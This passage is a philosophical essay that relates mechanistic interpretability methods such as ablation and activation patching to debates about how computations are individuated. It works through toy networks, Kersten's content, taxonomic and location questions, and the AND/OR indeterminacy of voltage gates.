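# What individuates a neural network's computation: the content, taxonomic and location questions

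## Circuits, computations and what it means to individuate one

In mechanistic interpretability, AI researchers look inside trained neural networks for the parts that produce a given behaviour and describe what those parts compute. Philosophers have asked for much longer what makes a physical process one particular computation rather than another. This question arises in interpretability when two researchers agree on every number inside a network and can both predict what it will do with any input, but still disagree about what it computes.

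### A network small enough to write out

Take a network that receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each of them either 1 or 2. Three intermediate units (researchers call them hidden units) calculate values from the inputs, and two output units calculate theirs from the hidden ones:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 3)
- y = h₁ + h₂
- z = h₃

The multipliers in these formulas, here 1 and −1, are the network's weights, and the −3 is a constant offset. In a real network, training sets such numbers, sometimes billions of them, by small adjustments until the outputs fit the data. One run from input to output is a forward pass, and the values the units take during it are activations. The weights stay the same from one pass to the next, while the activations depend on the input.

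| Input | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One researcher holds that the network checks whether the pair contains 1 and 2 once each. On her account, h₁ marks a descending pair, h₂ marks an ascending pair, and the output y is 1 if either is on. Her colleague holds that the network measures the distance between the two numbers. He takes h₁ and h₂ to be the two halves of a subtraction and y to be the distance. Both accounts fit every row. Both researchers can also calculate that y will be 4 for the inputs 5 and 9, but she considers 4 a meaningless result from an input outside the task, while he considers it the right answer.

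Disputes about larger networks resemble this one but are not always of the same kind. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a dispute about networks trained on group operations, which combine elements such as rotations or reshufflings. Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that such networks had learned an algorithm based on representation theory, which turns group elements into matrices. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this was incomplete and offered an account based on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides a group. A third team then found both accounts incomplete and proposed a broader one. New evidence and techniques advanced that dispute, but they cannot advance the dispute over y, because the formulas already give every fact about how the network in that case works.

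### Finding the circuit

A network's computational graph is a diagram with a dot for each unit and an arrow for each connection. A circuit is a part of that graph that accounts for a particular behaviour. In Barez and colleagues' definition, the circuit's dots may be components of the network or features (units of representation, explained below), and its arrows represent the flow of information between them. *Unboxing the Black Box*, another survey (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), adds that a circuit should be the smallest such part. The circuit for y's behaviour consists of both inputs, the units h₁ and h₂, the output y, and the arrows that join them. It excludes the unit h₃ and the output z.

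We can read this network's circuit from its formulas, but nobody can do that for a large language model, so researchers intervene on the model. The simplest intervention is ablation, which means disabling a component and recording what changes. Setting h₁ to zero makes y wrong only on the input 2, 1. Setting h₃ to zero never changes y. Some researchers set a component to its average activation instead of zero, which can give a different result. The average of h₁ over the four inputs is 0.25, and holding it there shifts y on every input, including the three that zeroing didn't affect. As Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, ablation is also hard to interpret when one neuron helps encode several unrelated things, because removing it disturbs all of them at once.

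Activation patching is more selective. Millière and Buckner explain it with a model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The researcher runs that prompt and stores the activations, then runs the same prompt with Germany in place of France and gets "Berlin". She then runs the Germany prompt again, but overwrites one component's activation with its stored value from the France run. If "Paris" becomes much more likely, that component carries information that helps cause the answer. In the small network, h₁ is 1 on the input 2, 1. Inserting that value into a run on the input 1, 1 raises the output y from 0 to 1.

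One can also patch in the opposite direction, from a contrasting run into the run of interest, and Barez and colleagues write the effect as a difference:

effect of a component = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

where M is a score taken from the output. With y itself as the score, 2, 1 as the input and replacement values from 1, 1, the effect of h₁ is 1 − 0 = 1 and the effect of h₃ is 1 − 1 = 0. Path patching does the same to a single arrow, so that it can show which connection matters as well as which unit.

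A candidate circuit then has to be both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. It is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when the researcher overwrites everything outside the circuit with activations from a contrasting run. The circuit for y meets both conditions perfectly, but circuits in real models seldom do. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour.

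None of this brings the two researchers closer to agreement. Patching h₁ = 1 into a run on the input 1, 2 leaves both hidden units on together, which no permitted input can do, and makes y equal 2, as both researchers predicted. She can say that both of her order tests came out positive, while he can say that the patch combined two halves of a subtraction that do not belong together.

### Vehicles and contents

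They differ at a later stage of the work. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, divide mechanistic interpretability into two stages. Researchers first find the part of the graph that drives the behaviour, then attach an algorithmic interpretation to it. They can state the search for a circuit as an optimisation problem and automate much of it. Interpretation still takes a lot of human labour, and it is the only stage still in dispute for the small network.

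Philosophers of computation distinguish an abstract computation from a physical system that implements it. The formulas above define an abstract computation, a mathematical object that would be the same even if nobody ever ran it. A laptop that runs the network is a physical system, and it implements the abstract computation when it carries that computation out. On the simplest account, this requires only that the laptop's physical states match the computation's values. Patterns of charge in the laptop's memory are paired with values of x₁, h₁ and the other variables, and the laptop implements the network if the charges for one set of values reliably cause the charges for the values that the formulas give next. Philosophers disagree about whether matching is enough.

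The physical state that a computation manipulates is a vehicle, and what the vehicle stands for is its content. Strictly speaking, the vehicle in the laptop is a pattern of charge, but interpretability researchers almost always treat the activation itself as the vehicle. For their purposes, weights and activations are the physical level, and two different chips that run the same file count as physically alike at that level. The two researchers agree about the vehicles but disagree about their content. She takes h₁ = 1 to stand for "the pair runs downwards", while he takes it to stand for the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂.

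The word "feature" obscures this distinction. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use it sometimes for something inside the network and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. The surveys are inconsistent in the same way. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka formally define a feature as a direction in activation space, which is a vehicle. (In the small network, no single unit carries the signed difference x₁ − x₂, but the combination h₁ − h₂ does, and that combination is such a direction.) Millière and Buckner define features as properties of the input data that the model represents, which are contents. Barez and colleagues combine the two, defining a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation both predicts a certain concept and is causally relevant to it.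 Their definition presupposes that one already knows which concept to name.

This problem also arises outside toy cases. Othello-GPT is a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. In 2023 Li and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a property off a network's activations, to recover whether each square of the board was black, white or empty. Their probes had to be nonlinear. Nanda and colleagues then showed, as Millière and Buckner report, that a linear probe is enough if the squares are labelled as the current player's, the opponent's or empty. Both teams altered the encoded board and saw the predicted moves change to match, so the causal tests did not favour either description. The second has the advantage of simpler decoding, which carries some weight but does not show that the network makes no use of information in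 a nonlinear form. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can also translate either description into the other.

### Function, algorithm, mechanism

"What the network computes" is also ambiguous in a way unrelated to content. It may mean a mathematical function, which pairs inputs with outputs, or an algorithm, the series of steps that leads from input to output. People often slip from either meaning into talking about the mechanism, the parts and causes that produce the output.

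Sun and Toneva give a clear example of two algorithms that compute the same function. The task is to decide whether a list of n numbers is a permutation of 1 to n, so 3, 1, 2 gets a yes and 1, 2, 2 gets a no. One algorithm sorts the list and compares the result with 1, 2, 3. It rejects 1, 2, 2 because the third number doesn't match. The other only looks for a repeat, and rejects the same list when it finds the second 2. This is enough because the list has n places and there are only n numbers to choose from, so a list without duplicates must contain every number. The two algorithms are nearly the same when n = 2, since a single comparison both sorts the pair and reveals a duplicate.

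For lists of ten, Sun and Toneva wrote six versions of these procedures, four that sort and two that count, directly into transformers, the type of network behind current language models. From each they generated 100 further networks with different architectures and weights, under constraints meant to preserve the procedure. Each family of 100 is then a case of one algorithm in many mechanisms. (All 600 networks are right at least 96 per cent of the time, so strictly they do not all compute one function. Two networks that err on different lists compute slightly different functions, and researchers overlook this when they speak of the same task.)

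A mechanism, in the usage that Williams and colleagues take from the philosophy of science, is a set of entities and activities organised so as to produce some phenomenon. Its parts have causal effects, and it can be broken. An algorithm leaves those details out. Millière and Buckner place mechanistic interpretability at the algorithmic level, a term from the vision scientist David Marr, while Barez and colleagues describe a circuit as a representation of a mechanism. Both can be right, but only if there is a way to get from the mechanism to the algorithm. It is also not obvious what counts as one mechanism. Williams and colleagues deny that a network has a single true decomposition into parts, and hold that different decompositions suit different explanatory purposes. For example, one can treat h₁ and h₂ as two components or treat the pair as one component that produces a gap, and no experiment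 rules out either choice.

### When two computations are the same

To individuate a computation is to say what makes it the particular computation it is, and so what would make another computation the same or different. "The same" has two meanings that are easily confused. The morning star and the evening star are the same planet, one thing with two names, which philosophers call numerical identity. Two copies of a novel are the same book in type, meaning that they are alike in the ways that matter for books. Sun and Toneva report Merullo and colleagues' finding that the small and medium versions of the language model GPT-2 use the same circuit for a certain task. Here "the same" must mean the same in type, because the two models share no parts.

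Whether two computations are of the same type depends on which similarities count. If we copy the small network, double the weights leading into h₁ and h₂, and halve the weights leading out, the copy has different weights and activations. It still computes the same function from inputs to y, and most people would say it does so by the same steps. The two networks therefore seem to be computationally identical, even though they lack physical identity (sameness of parts, states and causal relations at a stated grain).

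The reverse case is harder, and philosophers state it in terms of supervenience. Properties of one kind supervene on properties of another when the first cannot differ unless the second do. For example, a class's average mark supervenes on the pupils' individual marks because the average cannot change unless some mark does, although marks can change without changing the average. A network's function likewise supervenes on its wiring and weights, rounding errors aside. The harder question is whether everything about what it computes does too. Suppose that two exact copies of the small network are running, one in a device that checks shuffled pairs and one in a device that measures gaps. If they perform different computations, computational identity does not supervene on weights and activations. If it does supervene on them, the copies compute the same thing, and either one of the two researchers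 is wrong or the network has no computation as specific as they both suppose. The weights and activations would then fix the computation, but we might still not know how to work out the computation from the weights. Philosophers of computation divide the remaining dispute into questions of content, taxonomy and location.

In their recent survey, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define mechanistic interpretability as the study of networks' inner computations and their translation into "human-understandable algorithms". Barez and colleagues define it in theirs as characterising how a model computes its output, and they count work only if it examines the model's internals and backs causal claims with interventions. Neither survey specifies when two algorithms or computations are the same, though both rely on there being an answer. Barez and colleagues warn that two models with identical behaviour may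 carry out radically different computations, one of them relying on brittle shortcuts, so the standard has to be stricter than sameness of function. It also has to be looser than sameness of weights, because Kowalska and Kwaśnicka discuss the hypothesis that similar circuits recur across different models, which would be untenable if every difference in weights made a different circuit. Sun and Toneva write that the field has "no precise notion of a valid interpretation", and Barez and colleagues list as an open problem whether researchers should expect a unique mechanistic description.

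## Three questions about computation: content, taxonomy and location

Two philosophers who seem to disagree about what a system computes may be answering different questions. In *Wide Computation*, a doctoral thesis on computation in cognitive science, Luke Kersten (2020) separates three: whether computation needs representation, what distinguishes one computation from another, and whether a computing system can extend into its surroundings. The separation matters for his own view, which is that computing systems sometimes include parts of the world around a person or animal, yet neither content nor anything extrinsic individuates what they compute. That combination might be impossible if an answer to one question forced an answer to another.

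### Kersten's framework

Kersten first asks each question in open-ended form and then as a yes/no question, so that he can plot any view as a point in a space with three axes.

In yes/no form, the content question is whether computational systems necessarily involve representations, or semantic content. ("Semantic" means concerning what something stands for.) The taxonomic question is whether semantic or extrinsic properties are necessary to individuate computations. Extrinsic properties are those a thing has through its relations to other things. For example, a coin's status as legal tender is extrinsic, while its mass is intrinsic. Anyone who answers no to the taxonomic question thinks a system's own physical or functional properties are enough to tell its computation from others. The location question is whether computational systems ever include elements of the environment.

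Few of the people Kersten plots think the computing system can extend beyond the individual. In *Wide Computationalism* (1994), Wilson counts a person and the paper on which she multiplies as parts of one computing system. Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation on ships, treats the crew and its instruments as a single system. Among those who keep the system inside the individual, Zenon Pylyshyn represents the classical view that computing is manipulating representations, while David Chalmers ties computation to a system's causal organisation. In *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001), Shagrir argues that a system's own physical properties do not determine which computation it performs. Frances Egan individuates computations by the mathematical function computed. Gualtiero Piccinini, whom Kersten calls neutral on location, holds that computing systems are mechanisms of a certain kind.

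| | Can the system include its environment? | Does computing require representation? | Does individuation require semantic or extrinsic properties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | yes | yes | yes |
| Hutchins | yes | yes | no |
| Kersten | yes | no | no |
| Pylyshyn | no | yes | yes |
| Chalmers | no | yes | no |
| Shagrir | no | no | yes |
| Egan | no | no | no |
| Piccinini | neutral | not stated | neutral |

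Three yes/no questions allow eight combinations of answers, and the authors discussed here hold seven of them. Nobody holds the eighth, which is that computational systems can be wide and need no content, but that something semantic or extrinsic individuates them. Kersten places the authors as a rough guide to how people usually read them, and some of the placements turn out to be wrong.

### Two jobs for content

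A system might have to represent something in order to compute at all, yet what it represents might make no difference to which computation it performs. Similarly, a postal service may require an address on every letter but set the price by weight alone.

In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) distinguishes two tasks for a theory of computation. Classification separates systems that compute, such as brains and desktop computers, from those that don't, such as stomachs and hurricanes. Equivalence decides whether two computing systems perform the same type of computation. Shagrir attributes to the philosopher Jerry Fodor the view that representation matters for the first task but not the second. Fodor used his slogan "no computation without representation" to deny that the solar system computes, even though we can describe its motion with functions. But he sorted computations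 into kinds by their syntax, which is the form of the symbols and the rules for manipulating them, whatever the symbols mean. Kersten complains that earlier surveys, such as Nir Fresco's in 2014, define a semantic view as one that uses representation for both tasks, which excludes views that use it for only one.

The opposite combination is harder to defend. If content always helps determine which computation a system performs, then every computation has some content, and there is no computation without representation. Shagrir draws this consequence and concludes that it makes little sense to accept content for equivalence and reject it for classification. A weaker version is coherent, in which content distinguishes the computations that have it and something else distinguishes the rest. Tyler Burge, for example, has argued that what a visual state represents affects its computational identity,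 while also describing a particular process as computation without representation. Michael Rescorla explicitly defends a mixed position of this kind, in which content matters in cognitive science but not in much of computer science.

This limits Kersten's claim that no answer to one question commits anyone to an answer to another. Someone who says that individuation always requires semantic properties has to say yes to the content question as well. Kersten avoids the difficulty only because his taxonomic question covers semantic "or extrinsic" properties. A philosopher can say yes to it because they think computations are distinguished by evolutionary history or present surroundings, without appealing to representation. This wording keeps the questions independent, but it also means that people who disagree about whether content matters can both answer yes to the taxonomic question.

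### Where the vehicles are and what individuates them

Location and taxonomy are also easy to confuse, because both concern the outside world. A note to *In Defense of the Semantic View of Computation* (Shagrir 2018) distinguishes computational externalism from externalism about computation, a distinction that Shagrir credits to a referee and Kersten adopts. Computational externalism is the claim that some vehicles of computation lie outside the individual. Externalism about computation is a claim about what individuates computational states, wherever they are.

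One can hold externalism about computation without computational externalism, and vice versa. Suppose every vehicle in a chip is a voltage inside its casing, but the chip performs one computation in a thermostat and another in a lock, purely because of what it is connected to. Then externalism about computation is true of the chip and computational externalism is not. The reverse is true of Wilson's multiplier, who does half of her working on paper, if the organisation of the person and the paper together fixes what they compute. Some vehicles are then outside the person, but nothing outside the combined system helps individuate the computation.

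Writers do not use these labels consistently. In his 2001 paper, Shagrir used "computational externalism" for the thesis that computational theories make essential reference to the individual's environment, which is a thesis about individuation. *Miscomputing Individualistically* uses the phrase similarly, for the denial that a system's computational structure supervenes on its physical structure. The terms "wide location" and "wide individuation" are safer.

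### Does wide location bring wide individuation with it?

Wilson thinks it does. He argues against individualism, the doctrine that psychology should classify a person's states so that they supervene on that person's intrinsic physical properties. Individualists had argued that psychology treats mental states as computational, and that a person's computational states supervene on her intrinsic physical states. Wilson denies the second claim. He writes that not all of a wide system's states can be "taxonomized individualistically", because the system literally extends beyond the individual.

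His multiplication example shows why. Suppose two people are working out 27 × 14. One has written 108 for the first step, and the other has mistakenly written 118. Both have now looked away from the page, and their brains are in exactly the same state. If the page is part of the computing system, the two systems are in different computational states even though nothing inside the two people differs.

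Kersten agrees with Wilson about the page but rejects his inference. He holds that a system can extend into the environment without extrinsic features helping to individuate what it computes. The two positions are compatible if "extrinsic" is relative to something different in each. The 108 is outside the person, so it is extrinsic to the individual, and Wilson's conclusion follows. But it is inside the system made up of the person and the page, and is as intrinsic to that system as a charge in memory is to a laptop, so Wilson's conclusion does not follow if "extrinsic" means extrinsic to that system.

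Kersten's taxonomic question doesn't specify whether features are intrinsic relative to an individual or to a system. In the passage where he rejects the inference, he mentions the role of extrinsic features in wide "systems" and then, in the same sentence, properties intrinsic to an individual. Shagrir more consistently uses the system as the reference point. In 2001 he defined intrinsic properties as those a system has by virtue of itself, and in his 2022 book external features are those outside the computing system.

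Whether the two questions are independent depends on whether we measure from the individual or from the system. If we measure from the individual, anyone who answers yes on location must also answer yes on taxonomy, including Kersten. If we measure from the system, the questions are independent, but then Wilson's argument gives no reason to record his answer on taxonomy as yes. Egan argued in 1992 that molecular duplicates must be computational duplicates, and so that computational psychology is individualistic. Wilson replies that this follows only if we assume that the computing system and the person are the same thing. He does not dispute there that duplicates of the whole system compute alike. Wilson and Kersten should therefore get the same answer in the taxonomic column by either measure.

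"Narrow" and "wide" are better defined relative to the computing system than to the individual, because defining them relative to the individual makes the taxonomic question partly repeat the location question. Individuation is then narrow if it relies only on properties inside the system, wherever that system ends, and wide if it also relies on relations to things outside it.

### Placements that the authors' own words do not support

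Kersten uses two pairs of philosophers to argue that the content and taxonomic questions are independent. Shagrir and Egan both answer no to the content question, and Chalmers and Mark Sprevak both answer yes, but the members of each pair disagree on the taxonomic question. Kersten's classification of one philosopher in each pair is doubtful.

Chalmers does not make representation a condition of computing. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, he gives a version of the matching account of implementation, on which a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. Danielle Williams (2023), in *Implementation and Interpretation*, quotes another paper in which he writes that "computations are specified syntactically, not semantically". He adds there that all implementations of a computation may turn out to share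 some content, but that this should follow from the account, not be part of the definition. Chalmers therefore belongs with Egan, and Shagrir, in his book, classes his account as explicitly non-semantic. Reading "necessarily involve" loosely, to cover content that always accompanies computation without helping to define it, would not establish Kersten's "yes", because Chalmers says only that implementations may share such content.

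The case against Shagrir's "no" is even stronger, and he belongs with Pylyshyn. In his 2001 paper, Shagrir defends the thesis that content affects computational identity, at least in cognitive systems. He also suggests in a footnote that being individuated partly by content distinguishes computing systems from other physical processes. By 2006 he was giving representational content "an essential role" in sorting states and processes into computational types, and in his 2022 book he accepts content for both classification and equivalence. Kersten elsewhere cites the 2001 paper as an example of how semantic and externalist views used to go together.

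Wilson's "yes" on content rests on a later work, which allows for what he calls exploitative representation. An odometer, for instance, represents distance through the turning of the wheels, relying on a constant relation between the two. But allowing for representation does not amount to requiring it. In the 1994 paper, Wilson says that the computational level specifies symbols and rules without reference to "what, if anything, those symbols represent". Given this and the correction on taxonomy, he holds Kersten's own position, at least in the 1994 paper.

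The taxonomic question covers both semantic and extrinsic properties, and Piccinini's answers on the two may differ. Kersten calls him neutral, citing a passage in which Piccinini allows that one can individuate the functions computed over representations either semantically or non-semantically. But the question was whether semantic properties are necessary, and if either method works, they are not. In the earlier *Computation without Representation*, Piccinini says that semantic properties play no part in individuating computations, which he individuates by their functional properties. Shagrir, however, lists him among those who argue that external features matter. Piccinini thus answers no on semantic properties and, if Shagrir reads him correctly, yes on extrinsic ones. The passage Kersten cites also contains the missing answer on content. Piccinini remarks there that many computational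 vehicles have semantic properties, "though not all", and if some lack them, then computing does not require representation.

Egan's "no" on content is right only for specific content, such as the depth of a surface. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir explains that her recent book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, distinguishes this from a state's mathematical content, which is the number or other mathematical value the state stands for. She includes mathematical content in the computational theory and treats specific content as a gloss, a commentary that helps people connect the theory with what it is meant to explain. Egan confirms the second part of this account in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, where she denies that content determines a device's computational identity. If standing for a number counts as representation, her answer in both columns is "yes", so Kersten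 must mean specific content when he records it as "no" in both.

The corrections leave Kersten's two pairs without support, but other philosophers can replace Chalmers and Shagrir in them. Fodor requires content but individuates by syntax, which is the combination Kersten assigned to Chalmers. Several philosophers could replace Shagrir, who names Thomas Bontly, Amir Horowitz, Nicholas Shea and Piccinini as defending external individuation without committing themselves to the semantic view. The content and taxonomic questions can therefore be answered independently, except that a fully semantic taxonomy requires a yes on content.

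### Danielle Williams's three questions

Danielle Williams also divides the debate into three questions, but she divides it differently. Her implementation question is under what conditions a physical system implements a computational structure, such as a Turing machine (an idealised device that reads and writes symbols according to a table of rules). Her interpretation question is which computational process the system performs. Her individuation question is how computing systems differ from systems that do not compute.

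She therefore uses "individuation" for what Shagrir calls classification, whereas individuation in the sense used here presupposes that the system computes. A philosopher who answers her individuation question by pointing to representation thereby answers yes to Kersten's content question. His taxonomic question is closest to her interpretation question, but she asks which computation a given system performs, while he asks for the standard by which two computations count as the same or different. Someone could use that standard to establish that two machines perform the same computation without being able to say which computation it is. Her scheme has no counterpart to his location question, and his does not cover implementation.

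Danielle Williams hopes to reconcile semantic and non-semantic accounts of computation, which appear to be rivals. On her view, non-semantic accounts, like Chalmers's, explain how an abstract structure and a physical system match, while semantic accounts explain how to interpret what the system is doing. If she is right, one can accept an account of each kind. Shagrir's position already has this form. He takes implementation to be non-semantic and uses content to select which of the structures a system implements is the one it computes.

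This reconciliation doesn't resolve every dispute, because in some of them both sides are answering the same question. In their exchange over Egan's book, Shagrir and Egan discuss the same device, a gate connected to sensors and a moving arm, and both ask what determines the function it computes. Shagrir appeals to what its voltages represent. Egan replies that the relevant external facts are causal facts about how the device responds to its inputs, and that no facts about representation are needed. Piccinini's claim that content plays no part in individuation also directly contradicts Shagrir's view. Both sides could accept all of Danielle Williams's claims about implementation and still disagree about which computation the gate performs.

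### The questions applied to the small network

The small network whose output y the two researchers disagreed about is a concrete case for each question. Its formulas give an output for every pair of inputs but don't specify what the inputs represent. Kersten's answer to the content question implies that a laptop running the formulas is computing even if its activations represent nothing, whereas Fodor's implies that it is computing only if they represent something. The two researchers can assign different contents to h₁ without settling this, because either could accept or reject the claim that all computing requires content.

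The taxonomic question is closer to their dispute. In the earlier example, one of two exact copies is in a device that checks shuffled pairs and the other is in a device that measures gaps. If intrinsic properties are enough to individuate a computation, the copies perform the same one, because they share all their intrinsic properties. If semantic or extrinsic properties are also needed, the copies may perform different computations. Shagrir, for example, thinks that only some differences in content make a computational difference, so he could accept that the two devices have different contents and still hold that they perform the same computation.

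The location question arises once we add something to the network. Suppose the gap-measuring device passes each pair of neighbouring numbers in a list to the network and adds each value of y to a counter outside it. For the list 1, 2, 2, 1, the network returns 1, 0 and 1, and the counter finishes at 2, the total distance covered in going through the list. No unit in the network holds that total. If the counter is part of the computing system, the system computes total distances, but if it isn't, the network computes one gap at a time and the device uses the results. The counter's value is extrinsic to the network but intrinsic to the network and counter together, so we have to draw the system's boundary before we can decide whether this computation depends on anything extrinsic.

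## One device, several computations

To show that a single system can fit several computations, philosophers usually use an electronic gate with two input wires and one output wire, which is even simpler than the small network.

### Swapping the labels

Mark Sprevak's version of the gate uses only two voltages. Dewhurst (2016) describes it in *Individuation Without Representation* as outputting 5 V if both inputs are 5 V, and 0 V otherwise.

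| Input a | Input b | Output | If 5 V stands for 1 | If 5 V stands for 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

In logic, 1 means true and 0 means false. If 5 V stands for 1, the output is true only when both inputs are true, so the gate computes AND. If 5 V stands for 0, the output is false only when both inputs are false, so the gate computes OR. Engineers usually assign 1 to the higher voltage by convention, but nothing in the gate makes that assignment the correct one.

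The swap works because AND and OR are duals, so each turns into the other when we exchange 0 and 1 in the inputs and output. In symbols, the dual of a function f(a, b) is NOT f(NOT a, NOT b). For AND this gives NOT (NOT a AND NOT b), which is OR because it is true exactly when at least one of a and b is true.

Some functions survive the exchange unchanged. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, and it still does so after we swap the labels. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, point out that swapping labels creates no indeterminacy for these self-dual functions, but they are rare. Of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, only four are self-dual, and those four merely copy or invert one input and ignore the other. For n inputs, the share is

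2^(2^(n−1)) / 2^(2^n)

which for five inputs is 1 in 65,536. Fresco and colleagues use this result against the objection that indeterminacy affects only very small circuits. It concerns functions picked at random, and the functions that engineers build or that brains evolve to compute are not a random sample. Fresco and colleagues accordingly claim only to have shifted the burden of proof.

In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir call this kind of case interpretative indeterminacy. It also arises with numbers. Suppose a device adds, so that inputs of 2 and 3 give 5. If we instead take each value x to stand for 2^x, the same run becomes 4 × 8 = 32, and the device multiplies. A slide rule multiplies this way. Sliding one scale along another adds two lengths, but the marks are logarithmic, so the user reads off a product.

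Fresco and colleagues distinguish the accumulation of voltages from the addition of numbers. This is their reply to the objection that a device which turns 1 V and 2 V into 3 V simply adds, however anyone interprets it. The slide rule supports them, since lengths add on it as literally as voltages do in the device, yet people used slide rules to multiply.

### Moving the threshold

Sprevak's gate has two states, and only their labels are in question. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir describes a gate where the number of states is also unclear. It responds to three ranges of voltage: low (0 to 2.5 V), middle (2.5 to 5 V) and high (5 to 10 V). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. Describing it with only 0 and 1 requires grouping the middle range with either the low or the high range.

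| Inputs (in either order) | Output | Middle counts as 0 | Middle counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The gate computes AND if the middle voltage range counts as 0, and OR if it counts as 1. The higher voltages stand for 1 in both cases, so the difference doesn't come from swapping the labels 0 and 1.

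Papayannopoulos and colleagues call this functional indeterminacy. "Grouping indeterminacy" is a clearer name, because the question is which physical states count as the same computational state. This problem differs from relabelling. Anyone who knows the AND reading of a run of Sprevak's gate can work out the OR reading by exchanging every 0 and 1. No such translation exists for Shagrir's gate, because the AND reading groups middle voltage with low and the OR reading groups it with high. If the AND reading of an output is 0, the voltage may be low or middle, so the OR reading may be 0 or 1.

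The difference is easy to miss here because AND and OR are duals. Papayannopoulos and colleagues also describe a three-range gate that computes XOR on one grouping and OR on another. XOR is true when exactly one input is true. Swapping its labels gives a function that is true when both inputs are true or neither is, which is not OR, so only a regrouping can turn XOR into OR.

The gate's physics limits which groupings are possible. Suppose someone counts low and high voltages in Shagrir's gate as 0 and middle voltages as 1. Two low inputs give a low output, so 0, 0 → 0. But a low and a high input give a middle output, so 0, 0 → 1. The input labels don't determine the output label, so this grouping doesn't yield a gate. The AND and OR groupings pass this test, but one of Shagrir's other examples fails it. He says that device computes XOR with the threshold at 5 V and NAND (false only when both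 inputs are true) with the threshold at 2.5 V. At the lower threshold, two inputs of 6 V give an output of 0, as NAND requires, but two inputs of 3 V, which also count as 1s, give an output of 1 by his own specification.

Shagrir also considers larger circuits. Four of the AND/OR gates connected in series are either four ANDs or four ORs, never a mixture, because the grouping has to be the same throughout. He also describes a gate whose output is high if both inputs are high, low if at least one input is low, and middle otherwise. This gate computes AND on either grouping. A series of four gates that alternates the two kinds is therefore AND-AND-AND-AND on one grouping and AND-OR-AND-OR on the other. Shagrir thinks one could build very complex systems with two computations this way, though he admits he has no mathematical proof.

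The gate that computes AND at both thresholds gives an output in the middle range when both its inputs are 3 V. This event is 0, 0 → 0 with the threshold at 5 V and 1, 1 → 1 with the threshold at 2.5 V. The same physical event therefore counts as a different step under each grouping, even though the function computed is the same.

Groupings can also be finer or coarser. Papayannopoulos and colleagues describe a device whose output voltage is the product of its input voltages, so that 0.8 V and 0.5 V give 0.4 V. Its inputs always fall in one of three narrow ranges. If we count everything above 0.5 V as 1 and the rest as 0, the device is an AND gate. If we treat every voltage as distinct, it multiplies. If we then take each voltage to stand for its logarithm, it adds, so this device has both kinds of indeterminacy.

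### The same weights, two kinds of arithmetic

An invented example shows how interpretative indeterminacy can arise in a neural network. Suppose someone trains a network to add whole numbers modulo 4, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 4. The network has two rows of four input units and one row of four output units. The units in each row have indices 0 to 3, and the user enters a number in an input row by switching on the unit with that index. If the user switches on unit 1 in one row and unit 2 in the other, output unit 3 comes on, because 1 + 2 = 3. If the user switches on units 2 and 3 instead, output unit 1 comes on, because 2 + 3 = 5, which leaves a remainder of 1.

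A second user takes the unit with index k to stand for 2^k modulo 5.

| Index of the unit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the first user takes it to stand for | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| What the second user takes it to stand for | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The last entry is 3 because 2³ is 8, which leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 5. The second user reads the run 1 + 2 = 3 as 2 × 4 = 8, which leaves 3, and output unit 3 stands for 3. The same user reads the run with input units 2 and 3 as 4 × 3 = 12, which leaves 2, and output unit 1 stands for 2. All sixteen pairs of inputs work this way because multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents, and since 2⁴ = 16 leaves 1, only the exponent's remainder after division by 4 matters. So with the same weights and activations, the network both adds modulo 4 and multiplies the nonzero numbers modulo 5.

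As with the small network, activation patching cannot decide between the two users. If they patch unit 3 in as the first input of the run 1 + 2, the active output moves from unit 3 to unit 1. The first user expected this because 3 + 2 leaves 1, and the second because 3 × 4 leaves 2. Even if they knew every step inside the network, they could translate each one in the same way.

The earlier dispute about the small network's output y is also interpretative, as long as the inputs are only 1 and 2. Both researchers distinguish y = 0 from y = 1, but she reads the values as no and yes, while he reads them as distances. If larger inputs were allowed and she counted every positive y as a yes, they would also disagree about grouping, because he would still distinguish the distances 1, 2 and 3.

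### From several computations to every computation

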